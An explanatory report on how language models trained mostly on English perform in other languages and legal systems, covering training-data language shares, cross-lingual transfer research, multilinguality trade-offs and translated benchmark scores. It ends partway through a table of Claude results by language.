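# English-Dominant Language Models in Other Languages and Legal Systems: Transfer, Adaptation and Training from Scratch

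## Training on mostly English text, and the ways to adapt it

A large language model is a program that writes, sorts or searches text after training on a very large collection of it. Most well-known models are trained mainly on English, but people also use them in languages such as Japanese, Polish and Swahili, and ask them about tenancy in Osaka or inheritance in Kraków. A country that wants a model suited to its own language and courts can train an existing model further on local text or pay for a new one. The better choice depends on how much of what a model learns from English carries over, which may differ between long division and eviction law.

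### From text to a trained model

Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of a huge body of text, and developers adjust it after every batch to improve its predictions slightly. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. The language of the pretraining text matters because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family, a model learns the structure of language and much of its knowledge of the world during pretraining.

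A tokenizer is a fixed program that cuts text into tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The usual way to build one, byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The tokenizer in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* models has 201,088 tokens. Because the most frequent pairs are joined first, a tokenizer built from English text has tokens for whole English words but only for fragments of Thai ones. A Thai sentence therefore takes more tokens than its English translation, and more computation to process.

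Parameters are the billions of numbers inside the model that training adjusts. To see whether training is working, developers keep some text out of it and compute the held-out loss on that text. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did, averaged over the text. Lower is better: a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave it a tenth would have 2.30. A tokenizer that splits one language into more tokens than another changes this average, which makes losses hard to compare across languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study based on 774 multilingual training experiments, therefore used a form of the loss that does not depend on the vocabulary. Loss also measures only how well a model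 predicts text, so a model with a low loss on legal prose can still get the law wrong.

Researchers count the cost of training in arithmetic operations, and a rule of thumb gives the total:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model makes its prediction using roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then uses about four more operations per parameter to work out the correction, for a total of about six. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is the figure Meta reports. Because the calculation is the same for any language, a token of Japanese takes as much computation to train on as a token of English, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation who adds Japanese has to leave something else out.

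All of this describes generative models, which produce text one token after another. Encoder models, such as Google's BERT, learn by predicting masked words from the text on both sides. They turn a passage into a set of numbers that other software can use for search or classification, and they do not write answers. Meta used small encoders to score the quality of web pages for the Llama 3 training data. Many of the older legal models are also encoders, and an encoder's gain in sorting court decisions is weak evidence that a generative model would answer legal questions better.

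### How English the training text is

An English-dominant model is one whose pretraining text is mostly English. The clearest published case is still Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which lists the share of each language in its pretraining data. English made up 89.70 percent, and another 8.38 percent was labelled "unknown", part of it program code. Another 26 languages made up the remaining 1.9 percent, the largest being German at 0.17 percent. Meta warned that the model "may not be suitable for use in other languages". *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that English made up 92.65 percent of the training data for OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.

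Llama 3's training data was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual tokens, so English prose made up less than 92 percent of it. Meta chose the multilingual share by experiment, to balance scores on English tests against scores on tests in other languages.

The web is much less English than that. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) identified the language of 100,000 documents from CommonCrawl, the public archive of web pages that most developers use, and found that 43.0 percent were in English, 9.8 percent in Russian and 6.4 percent in German. English's share therefore roughly doubles between the archive and the finished training set.

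A low percentage can also understate how much text in another language an English-dominant model has seen, at least when the language is a large one. Takase and Honda estimate that Japanese made up only 1.8 percent of the text behind Llama 3.1, the July 2024 release of the family, but that is about 274 billion of some 15 trillion tokens.

### Estimating shares that developers keep to themselves

Few developers have followed Llama 2's example. European Union law now requires the makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks them only to describe the languages covered, not to disclose the exact mix of sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "multilingual, with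 strong English coverage", but gives no percentages. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the data for its open models as "mostly English". *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, had located 80 summaries and listed 46 further models that appeared to need one but had none.

Takase and Honda at CyberAgent estimated the mix of languages in the training data of models whose parameters anyone can download. A pretrained model given only the marker that opens a document will still generate text, and each language should appear about as often as it did in training. They had each model generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens this way, labelled the language of each sequence with fastText, a language-identification program, and used the resulting shares as their estimate.

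Llama 2 served as the check because the true language shares of its training data are public. For its 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions, the estimated and published rankings of languages had Kendall correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. This coefficient is the share of language pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Ties aside, a value of 0.80 means that nine out of ten pairs appear in the same order.

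That is good agreement, though the other checks gave lower figures. Two more runs of the 13-billion-parameter model with different random seeds gave 0.70 and 0.71. OLMo, an American model with a public corpus, gave 0.71. Two sizes of LLM-jp, from a Japanese research consortium, gave 0.61 and 0.63, perhaps because Takase and Honda had to approximate its corpus by sampling from the parts. The figure dropped to about 0.6 for further tuned versions of Llama 2, so they used only models that had not been tuned after pretraining. The method is therefore of little use for the leading commercial assistants, whose makers release only the tuned product.

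A rank correlation also tests only the order of the languages, not the size of their shares. Most of Llama 2's languages have shares between 0.01 and 0.17 percent. At 0.01 percent, a language would account for about ten sequences in 100,000, so chance could change the order at the bottom of the list. The estimates for larger shares are probably more reliable. For Llama 3.1, the estimated non-English share is 7.7 percent, close to the 8 percent that Meta reported, but the two figures are comparable only if fastText classified nearly all the code and mathematics as English. The shares below, in percent, are best treated as approximate. They are Takase and Honda's estimates, except for the Llama 2 row, which gives Meta's figures.

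| Text collection or model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl (sample) | 43.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 89.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7 | 0.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 0.4 | 22.8 |
| Sarashina2.2 (SB Intuitions, Japan) | 73.7 | 21.3 | 2.0 |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | 63.4 | 36.4 | 0.1 |

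Even the Chinese and Japanese developers, on these estimates, trained mostly on English.

Another approach infers the mix of languages in the training text from the tokenizer. Byte pair encoding adds joined pairs in order of frequency, so their order reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, and *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses that order to reconstruct the mix. But a developer may build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another, as Meta seems to have done with Llama 3. Meta kept the roughly 100,000 pairs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. The paper estimates that 48.5 percent of the text behind the added pairs was in languages other than English, six times their share of the tokens used to train the model.

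### Four ways to get a model for another language

For a ministry that wants a model that works well in Japanese, the cheapest option is to use an English-dominant model as it is, perhaps including relevant Japanese documents with each question. The ministry then depends on whatever Japanese text the developer included in training, and on which languages the developer intended the model to be used in. Meta pretrained the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, on multilingual text but intended them for use in English. The versions released that July were the first in the family that Meta offered as multilingual.

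The ministry could instead continue the pretraining by training the finished model on Japanese text with the same next-token prediction. Swallow's developers did this to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 210 billion Japanese tokens. By the formula above, training on that text took about 1.4 percent of the computation Meta had used for the original 15 trillion tokens. The method is popular because developers don't have to repeat the original training, although Takase and Honda argue that, for knowledge of Japan, this advantage disappears when one counts only the computation used on Japanese. The main hazard is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities as the model trains on new text, and developers guard against it by replaying some of the original English.

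Training from scratch means starting from random parameters rather than from an existing model. A country can do this with many languages at once, as Switzerland did. *Apertus* (2025) describes a model trained on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the mixture set aside for languages other than English. The data for its successor, Apertus 1.5, also had a legal emphasis. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists 17 trillion tokens, including Swiss court decisions and a multilingual collection of statutes, case law and contracts from several jurisdictions. When one model is trained on many languages, training in one may improve another (cross-lingual transfer) or make it worse (interference), and Longpre and colleagues measured both effects.

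The country can also train a model from scratch on a mainly domestic corpus, meaning text produced in and about the country itself. It then controls the sources, the licences and the tokenizer from the start, but pays for everything. LLM-jp and Sarashina are the Japanese examples, though the table shows that "mainly domestic" is used loosely, since both are English-dominant by the strict definition. They were still trained on far more Japanese than Llama 3.1, with an estimated 911 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter LLM-jp-3.1 and 2.3 trillion for the 3-billion-parameter Sarashina2.2, against 274 billion for Llama 3.1. Longpre and colleagues trained 280 single-language models, but for experiments and at modest sizes.

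### Languages and legal systems

A jurisdiction is a territory or authority whose law governs a question, such as a country or, often, a state or province within one. Most belong to one of two broad traditions. In common-law jurisdictions, such as England, India and most of the United States, the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones, so lawyers look for the rule in past cases as well as in statutes. Civil-law jurisdictions, such as France, Germany, Japan and Brazil, start from comprehensive codes. Their court decisions interpret the code and may carry great weight with later judges, but generally do not bind them. The difference is one of degree, since common-law parliaments also pass many statutes and civil-law judges pay close attention to their supreme courts. Some places combine the two, such as Quebec, which has a civil code for private law but is part of a largely common-law country.

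Transfer between languages is a separate problem from transfer between legal systems, because legal borders and language borders don't always coincide. Germany and Austria share a language but have different civil codes, so a model could advise a tenant in Vienna in faultless German but apply Germany's law. Switzerland has one federal civil code in German, French and Italian, so a model might learn a rule from German text but fail to produce it when asked in Italian.

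English training text also covers some countries more than others. When Meta counted nationality words in the English part of Llama 2's corpus, "American" appeared in 69.4 percent of the documents that mentioned any nationality on its list, and "Indian", the next most common, in 16.5 percent. Such text probably contains far more American law than Indian law, although lawyers in both countries write in English.

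A Japanese bar exam tests a model's Japanese and its knowledge of Japanese law together, so a poor score does not show which one caused the errors. Separating the two requires varying one while holding the other fixed. For example, researchers could ask the same question of Japanese law in English and in Japanese, or ask about the same facts in the same language under the laws of two countries.

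## Why training in English helps in other languages, and when it does not

Llama 2 was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens of English and 3.4 billion of German, a ratio of more than 500 to one, yet it can complete a simple German sentence correctly. Much of what the model learned from English may also help it in German, or 3.4 billion tokens may simply be enough to learn some German. Which explanation is right matters to a country deciding what to pay for. If the ability comes mainly from English, adding a little text in the country's own language achieves a lot. Otherwise, the country needs as much of that text as it can find.

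### From word fragments to shared meaning

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix to get a long list of numbers called a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama 2 and 80 in the largest. Each layer adds a correction that depends on the token and on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model scores the vector against every entry in its vocabulary and converts the scores into a probability for each possible next token.

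Languages overlap first in their vocabulary. "Information" is a word in English, French and German, and a tokenizer may well use the same token for all three. The model can then use what it learned about that token from English text when it processes French. The same is true of names, numerals and program code. Shared tokens help less between languages with different scripts. English and Thai, for example, share few tokens beyond digits and borrowed names.

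The early layers do work that is specific to each language, such as joining fragments into words. In the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning produce similar vectors whatever their language, and the late layers turn the result into words in the appropriate language. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes this as mapping into a shared concept space, some processing there, and mapping out again. On this account, when a French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit", the early layers identify the French word, the middle layers get from smallness to largeness much as they would for an English or Chinese prompt, and the late layers produce "grand". If the middle layers have already learned about opposites from English text, the model needs French text mainly to learn how to map French words into the shared space and back out.

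However, the middle layers can transfer only what the model learned in training. If a rule of Polish inheritance law appears in no English text, the model cannot learn it from English, no matter how much the two languages have in common.

### How researchers found the shared layers

The early evidence came from multilingual BERT, an encoder that Google trained on separate bodies of text in 104 languages. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) trained it further on labelled examples of a task in one language, then tested it on the same task in another. Transfer worked even between languages with different scripts, so shared subwords could not fully explain it. It worked best between languages with similar grammar and was consistently poor for some pairs.

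Multilingual BERT was pretrained on text in all 104 of its languages. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) started instead with a model trained on one language, froze its layers, and learned only a new embedding matrix from text in a second language. The resulting model was competitive with multilingual BERT, which suggests that layers trained on one language can work for another once the model has embeddings for the new language's tokens.

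Both of these were encoders. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined what Llama 2, a generative model, computes between reading a prompt and answering it. It used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's vector into token probabilities as though it had come from the last layer. In one test, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur". The final layer correctly ranked "花" first. In the intermediate layers, the most likely token was "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

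They repeated this with 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, using all three sizes of Llama 2. When the model translated into Chinese or filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle layers. The Chinese word's probability overtook it later and jumped in the last five layers.

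Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama 2 use a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages. The nearest word to the concept of a flower would then be the English one, even if the model has not translated anything. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model translates the prompt into English, works on it there and translates the answer back. Their test used single words with obvious answers and a model whose training text was 90 percent English, so it is weak evidence about longer reasoning or about models trained on a more even mix of languages.

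Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar but more detailed test. The researchers broke the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time, into features, which are patterns that each respond to one recognisable idea. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. They had to apply the new features at several times their normal strength, but the result still indicates that the shared features help to cause the answer.

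Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did, so sharing seems to grow with model size. Anthropic says this suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. That is plausible for skills, but the experiment tested opposites, which every language has. It did not test whether the model can use a fact in one language when only another language's text contains it.

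### Whether the shared layers depend on English

Wendler's and Anthropic's teams both studied finished models, so they could not vary the training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20 and 90 percent of the text, and one further model learned from the other four languages in equal parts, with no English. For each feature they counted the passages in each language that activated it, and calculated how evenly the activity was spread:

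score = −Σ pₗ log pₗ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language l. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that divides its activity equally between two languages scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, whatever the mix of languages. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. The middle layers can therefore share features across languages without English, though English does influence those features when it dominates the training text. As its share of the text grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77 to 84 percent.

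Models still generally do better in English than in other languages, which is puzzling if they process all languages in the same middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues trace much of the gap to the layers before and after these. They built their tokenizer from equal amounts of text in the five languages, but it still split many Arabic words into small fragments, which the model reassembled in its first few layers. When they trained the models further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features changed mostly in the late layers, where those for the chosen language grew stronger. This may partly explain why continued pretraining can improve a model's performance in a language with so much less text than the original training used. But their largest models had only 178 million parameters, and a model a thousand times that size could have other weaknesses.

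Work from 2026 supports the idea that languages share machinery inside a model, but makes that machinery look less neutral between languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located the activity inside a model that governs a grammatical choice in one language and tested whether altering it had the same effect in another. Across fifteen languages and four models, shared mechanisms governed the agreement of verbs with their subjects, the gender of pronouns, and questions that move the object to the front, such as "What did she buy?"

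Yet *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) notes that models keep information about the language alongside the shared meaning, and that closely related languages have more similar vectors than distant ones. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that language-specific features are represented "everywhere", and describes the shared space as built around whichever language dominates the training data.

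Training in another language can also change how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained bilingual models on the same English documents and varied only the additional language, using eight in total. The additional language changed how the model arranged English concepts relative to one another, most of all in the middle layers, and the differences were already present at the first saved checkpoint. A model also trained on Japanese may therefore represent even an English legal term slightly differently, although nobody has shown that this changes its answers.

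### Foreign text inside "English" corpora

A model that learned only from English and then worked in German would be strong evidence for transfer, but such models may not exist. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran the fastText language identifier over six corpora that developers had used as English text, including C4, a web corpus whose makers had already filtered out pages in other languages. They estimated that each corpus contained between 300,000 and 406 million foreign tokens. The identifier makes some mistakes. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 flagged lines from each corpus, about a quarter of those from a collection of stories were in English. Across the six corpora, however, most of the flagged lines were entirely in another language.

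They then tested three nominally English models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, in more than 50 languages. One task was to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. T5 did this better than multilingual BERT in German and Portuguese, even though only about 0.2 percent of its training text was not English. RoBERTa, with about 0.8 percent, did better than T5 on average. RoBERTa also tended to be more accurate in languages that appeared more in its training text, with a rank correlation of 0.51 to 0.67. The correlation was weaker for BERT (0.31 to 0.37) and T5 (0.13), probably because those two models replace many unfamiliar characters with a blank placeholder. A language's similarity to English generally predicted accuracy less well, particularly for RoBERTa.

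In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Monolingual Models*, Gogoulou, Ekgren and colleagues (2021) took models pretrained in four other languages and continued their pretraining on English text. On GLUE, a standard set of English tests, all of them beat an English model trained from scratch. But if the original corpora contained some English, as web text in most languages probably does, part of that advantage came from earlier exposure to English rather than from transfer between languages.

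We cannot tell from correlations how well RoBERTa would have done if it had been trained on no foreign text at all. Blevins and Zettlemoyer say we could find out by retraining the models on text verified to be only English, but they think it nearly impossible to collect enough.

Researchers have run a narrower version of the test by removing only documents that mix languages. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) found that 1.4 percent of the natural-language training examples for PaLM, a Google model trained on 780 billion tokens, were bilingual. These examples included more than 30 million unintentional translation pairs between English and 44 other languages, from which a model could learn which words correspond.

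*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained with and without bilingual documents. Without them, translation quality fell by 56 percent on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and adding translated text back largely restored it. Scores on questions that crossed languages fell by less than 10 percent, and scores on understanding and reasoning hardly changed. Bilingual documents therefore apparently matter much more for translation than for reasoning in a second language. But the models still trained on single-language pages in each language, and the experiment does not show how much of their reasoning ability came from those pages.

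Some text in the second language seems to be necessary. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how much the concepts activated by English sentences and their Mandarin translations overlap beyond chance. This excess overlap was close to zero in GPT-2, an older model trained almost entirely on English, and higher in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. Contamination and transfer are therefore compatible explanations. A model needs some German to connect German words to its middle layers, and English can then add to what those layers do. A country needs to know how much less local text a model requires when it is also trained on English.

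### What one language is worth to another

Longpre and colleagues measured this saving in tokens. They trained one model on the target language alone and another on equal parts of the target and a source language, and counted how many tokens each needed to reach the same held-out loss in the target language. The bilingual transfer score is

score = (2 × M − B) / M

where M is the number of tokens that the single-language model needed and B is the total for the bilingual one. The factor of two is there because only half of the bilingual model's text is in the target language. If the source language made no difference, that model would need exactly twice as many tokens, and the score would be zero.

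Suppose a Polish-only model reaches some loss after 42 billion tokens, and a model trained on half Polish, half English reaches the same loss after 70 billion. The score is (84 − 70) / 42 = 0.33. The bilingual model was trained on 35 billion tokens of each language, so 35 billion tokens of English replaced 7 billion of Polish, a ratio of five to one. A score of 1 would mean that a token of English helped as much as a token of Polish.

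Despite this positive score, the bilingual model took two-thirds more computation to reach the same loss in Polish as a model trained on Polish alone. Adding English is useful if Polish text is scarce or the developer wants a model that also knows English. If Polish text is plentiful and the developer needs only Polish, training on Polish alone takes less computation.

The full matrix covers 38 languages in both directions, or 1,444 combinations including each language paired with itself. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 of these pairs directly, using 2-billion-parameter models, so most of the matrix is estimated. To make the estimates, they trained a multilingual model further on one language at a time, recorded how its loss changed in the others, and used a statistical model to convert these changes into scores. The statistical model performed well, accounting for 85 percent of the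 variation among measured pairs it had not been fitted to.

In the 30-language version that the study presents first, English is among the five best source languages for 19 of the 30 targets, more than any other language. French is among the best five for 16, Spanish for 13 and, more surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. Related languages also help each other, as with Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay.

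A score can rank among the best five and still be negative. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the bilingual model needed about 12 and 20 percent more target-language text, respectively, than the single-language model. Mixing two languages therefore typically caused mild interference. English to Chinese is one of the study's examples of interference, and Urdu and Pashto did badly with every other language. Larger models had less interference, and their worst scores were closer to zero, so interference is probably weaker at the size of today's leading models than these figures suggest.

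Script mattered more than language family, though each had its own effect. Longpre and colleagues think this suggests that shared subwords are a main source of transfer, more than similar grammar is. This conflicts slightly with the multilingual BERT experiments, in which the model transferred between scripts. But those experiments measured performance on a task after training, while the transfer score measures how quickly a model learns to predict text, much of which is spelling and common words. Training in English could interfere with Chinese by this measure and still carry over some arithmetic ability.

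Transfer is also often one-sided. Across all language pairs, there was almost no correlation (−0.11) between how much one language helps another and how much it is helped in return. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi help each other unequally, as do Russian and Vietnamese. English seems to gain less from other languages than they gain from it. A government therefore cannot assume that because English improves its own model, adding its language will improve a foreign developer's English model.

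Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether adding a related language helps more than adding English. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on groups of Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages, adding English, Russian or both. English and Russian worked about equally well when the added language made up no more than half of the text. At 60 percent and above, which left little text for the smaller languages, Russian was slightly better. Adding both gave the lowest loss. For a language such as Belarusian, then, a close relative matters most when Belarusian text is scarce.

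### The curse of multilinguality

A model has a fixed number of parameters, and every language it learns uses some of them. Beyond a certain point, adding languages makes the model worse at each one, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 8,400 small models on 250 languages. For a language with very little text, adding a billion tokens of other languages helped about as much as adding 22 percent more text in that language. For a language with plenty of text, adding the other languages hurt as much as removing 63 percent of its own text. But their largest model had only 45 million parameters, so the added languages quickly used up its capacity.

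Longpre and colleagues extended the test to 8 billion parameters and mixtures of up to 50 languages, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The middle term is the error from limited model size, which grows with K because more languages share the same parameters. The last term is the error from limited text, which shrinks slightly as K grows because text in one language also helps the model learn others. Both exponents on K are small, so both effects of adding languages are mild.

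The formula also gives the way to add languages that takes the least compute without making the model worse in any of them. Covering four times as many languages takes about 2.74 times the total tokens and 1.4 times the parameters. For example, expanding a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens from ten languages to forty would take 2.8 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Each language would then have about 27 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, or 32 percent fewer.

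The saving in computation is much smaller. Training one model on forty languages instead of ten takes 2.74 × 1.4, or about 3.8, times as much computation, while training four separate ten-language models takes four times as much. The single model therefore saves about 4 percent of the computation, compared with a third of the text. A country with little text has more to gain from joining such a project than one that lacks only money for computing.

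Foroutan and colleagues found almost no curse of multilinguality. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion tokens of English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each language appeared in proportion to the text available on the web, the held-out loss in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. English benchmark scores changed by half a point, well within the margin of error. Results in the other languages were also stable.

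Foroutan and colleagues got a different result when they gave small languages a larger share of training through temperature sampling, a common method. At their setting, a language with a hundredth as much text as another gets about a quarter as much training. English loss then rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the average loss in other languages rose by up to 0.1. They attribute this mainly to the poorer quality of the text in very small languages, which now appears much more often in training.

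Much of the apparent conflict with Longpre and colleagues comes from how each team divided the text. In natural proportions, the 375 extra languages have so little text in total that they displace almost no German or French. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so each added language displaced as much text as any other. They also compared their multilingual models with single-language ones, while Foroutan and colleagues started from 25 languages, when some of the damage may already have occurred. The number of languages a model is trained on is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles any one of them, and the number of tokens per language is more informative.

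*Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) also reports no significant curse of multilinguality. It compared models of one, two, three and four languages, each trained on 515 billion tokens, and performance in English, French and German held steady as the number of languages increased. This was an easy case, though, because all four languages were European and used the Latin script, and the French, German and Spanish texts were machine translations of the English ones. A fact dropped from the English half of a two-language mix could therefore still appear in the French half.

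The order in which languages enter the training data seems to matter little. Foroutan and colleagues started training with English alone for the first quarter, or with English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, before adding the rest. Each switch temporarily raised the loss in the languages already in use. By the end of training, the loss in the other languages was about the same as when all the languages were included from the start.

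The same team also tested whether English crowds out other languages. With the total held at 100 billion tokens, the average loss in about 29 other languages stayed fairly flat until English made up about 40 percent of the text, then rose. When the researchers instead kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, up to 60 percent of the mix, performance in those languages did not suffer. The harm in the first test therefore came from cutting text in the other languages to make room for English.

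But the added English did not help the other languages much either. In the largest run, the model was trained on 135 billion tokens of English, and its loss and benchmark scores in the other languages were about the same as without it. Those languages averaged roughly 3 billion tokens each, close to the amount of German in Llama 2's training data. The model had only 1.1 billion parameters, so it may have had little reasoning ability to transfer, and larger models share more between languages. For predicting text, however, a few billion tokens of a language already seem to provide most of what English could have added.

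## General skills and local knowledge: how large the language gap is

Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts Japanese text, but a Japanese ministry also wants to know whether the model can do arithmetic in Japanese and whether it knows when Japan's tax year ends. A model can have the general skill without the local knowledge, or the reverse, so a single score for a language can be misleading.

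### Telling a skill from a fact

A general skill is one for which the correct answers don't depend on language or country, such as long division or checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Local knowledge is knowledge of one country's culture, institutions or law. Roughly, an exam question tests a general skill if a clever reader who knew nothing about any particular country could still answer it.

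An American exam question about the causes of the Civil War tests local knowledge of the United States, even when it is translated into Japanese. It can look like a test of general skill because the right answer is the same in Tokyo as in Boston, but our imaginary reader could not answer it. The ministry cannot use a good score on it to judge whether the model knows Japan.

Word problems can depend on local customs too. "How many quarters make three dollars?" is hard to answer without knowing American coins, even when the question is in perfect Swahili. If the problem includes the fact that a quarter is worth 25 cents, only the arithmetic is left. Similarly, applying a statute to a set of facts is mostly a general skill when the text is provided, while knowing its contents without seeing it is local knowledge.

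Both kinds of question also require the model to read and write the language. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) call this ability linguistic fluency. They distinguish it from localization, which means basing an answer on the place where the language's speakers live, and argue that most multilingual tests mix the two.

### Arithmetic and exam questions in translation

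Researchers usually compare a general skill across languages by translating one set of questions into all of them. MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) does this with 250 word problems first written in English. Takase and Honda tested four open models from 2024 and 2025 on it, with six worked examples before each problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in seven of the eleven languages, and the average for the ten languages other than English.

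| Model | English | Spanish | French | Japanese | Thai | Telugu | Swahili | Average without English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 78.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 87.2 | 86.4 | 64.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 96.0 | 92.4 | 80.4 | 75.6 | 88.8 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion) | 95.6 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 88.8 | 84.0 | 74.4 | 84.6 |

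The average gap to English is 18.5 points for Llama 3.1, 15.4 for Qwen 2.5 and about 11 for the two newer models. Scores rose most in the languages where the models had been weakest. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, which have the same number of parameters, scores rose by 26 points in Telugu, 17.6 in Swahili and 8.4 in English.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the test. Both newer models did worse in French and Japanese than in Telugu, although the web has far more French and Japanese text. With 250 problems, chance alone can move a score near 80 percent by about five points either way. That could explain the small difference for French, but it is less convincing for Japanese, where the gap is six to seven points in both models. Likelier causes are faulty translations or a scoring program that misreads how some answers are written. If a problem is mistranslated, a model can solve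 the version it was given correctly and still be marked wrong.

The gap also appears on harder questions. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a multilingual test for advanced models, translated from the English exam MMLU-Pro. Takase and Honda found that the tuned version of Qwen 2.5 scored 68.7 percent on the English version and 61.2 percent on the Japanese one, a drop of about a ninth. Llama 3.1, the smaller model, dropped by about a third, from 43.5 to 28.7 percent.

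Scores on the Japanese versions of these tests rose with the logarithm of the total computation used for training in all languages, as expected if most of the ability carries over. The fit was loose, with total computation accounting for about 60 percent of the variation between models, but Takase and Honda compared models from different developers, which differed in much besides the amount of training. Scores on tests of Japanese culture rose with the computation used for training on Japanese text, which suggests that the distinction between skills and local facts is real.

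Takase and Honda also cite earlier work in which models scored higher on such tests when the prompt told them to reason in English. These models had the skill but applied it less well in the other language. As Takase and Honda point out, a developer who cares only about translated tests therefore has little reason to add much non-English text to the training data. The model's knowledge of other countries is weaker as a result.

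### The leading commercial models

The figures for Claude, GPT and Gemini come mostly from their developers and mostly from one test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). It has four-option multiple-choice questions in English on the sciences, humanities and social sciences, and professional translators have produced versions in 14 other languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for programmers, gives results by language for three Claude models from 2025, each as a percentage of the same model's English score.

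| Language | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1 | 98.2 | 96.4 |
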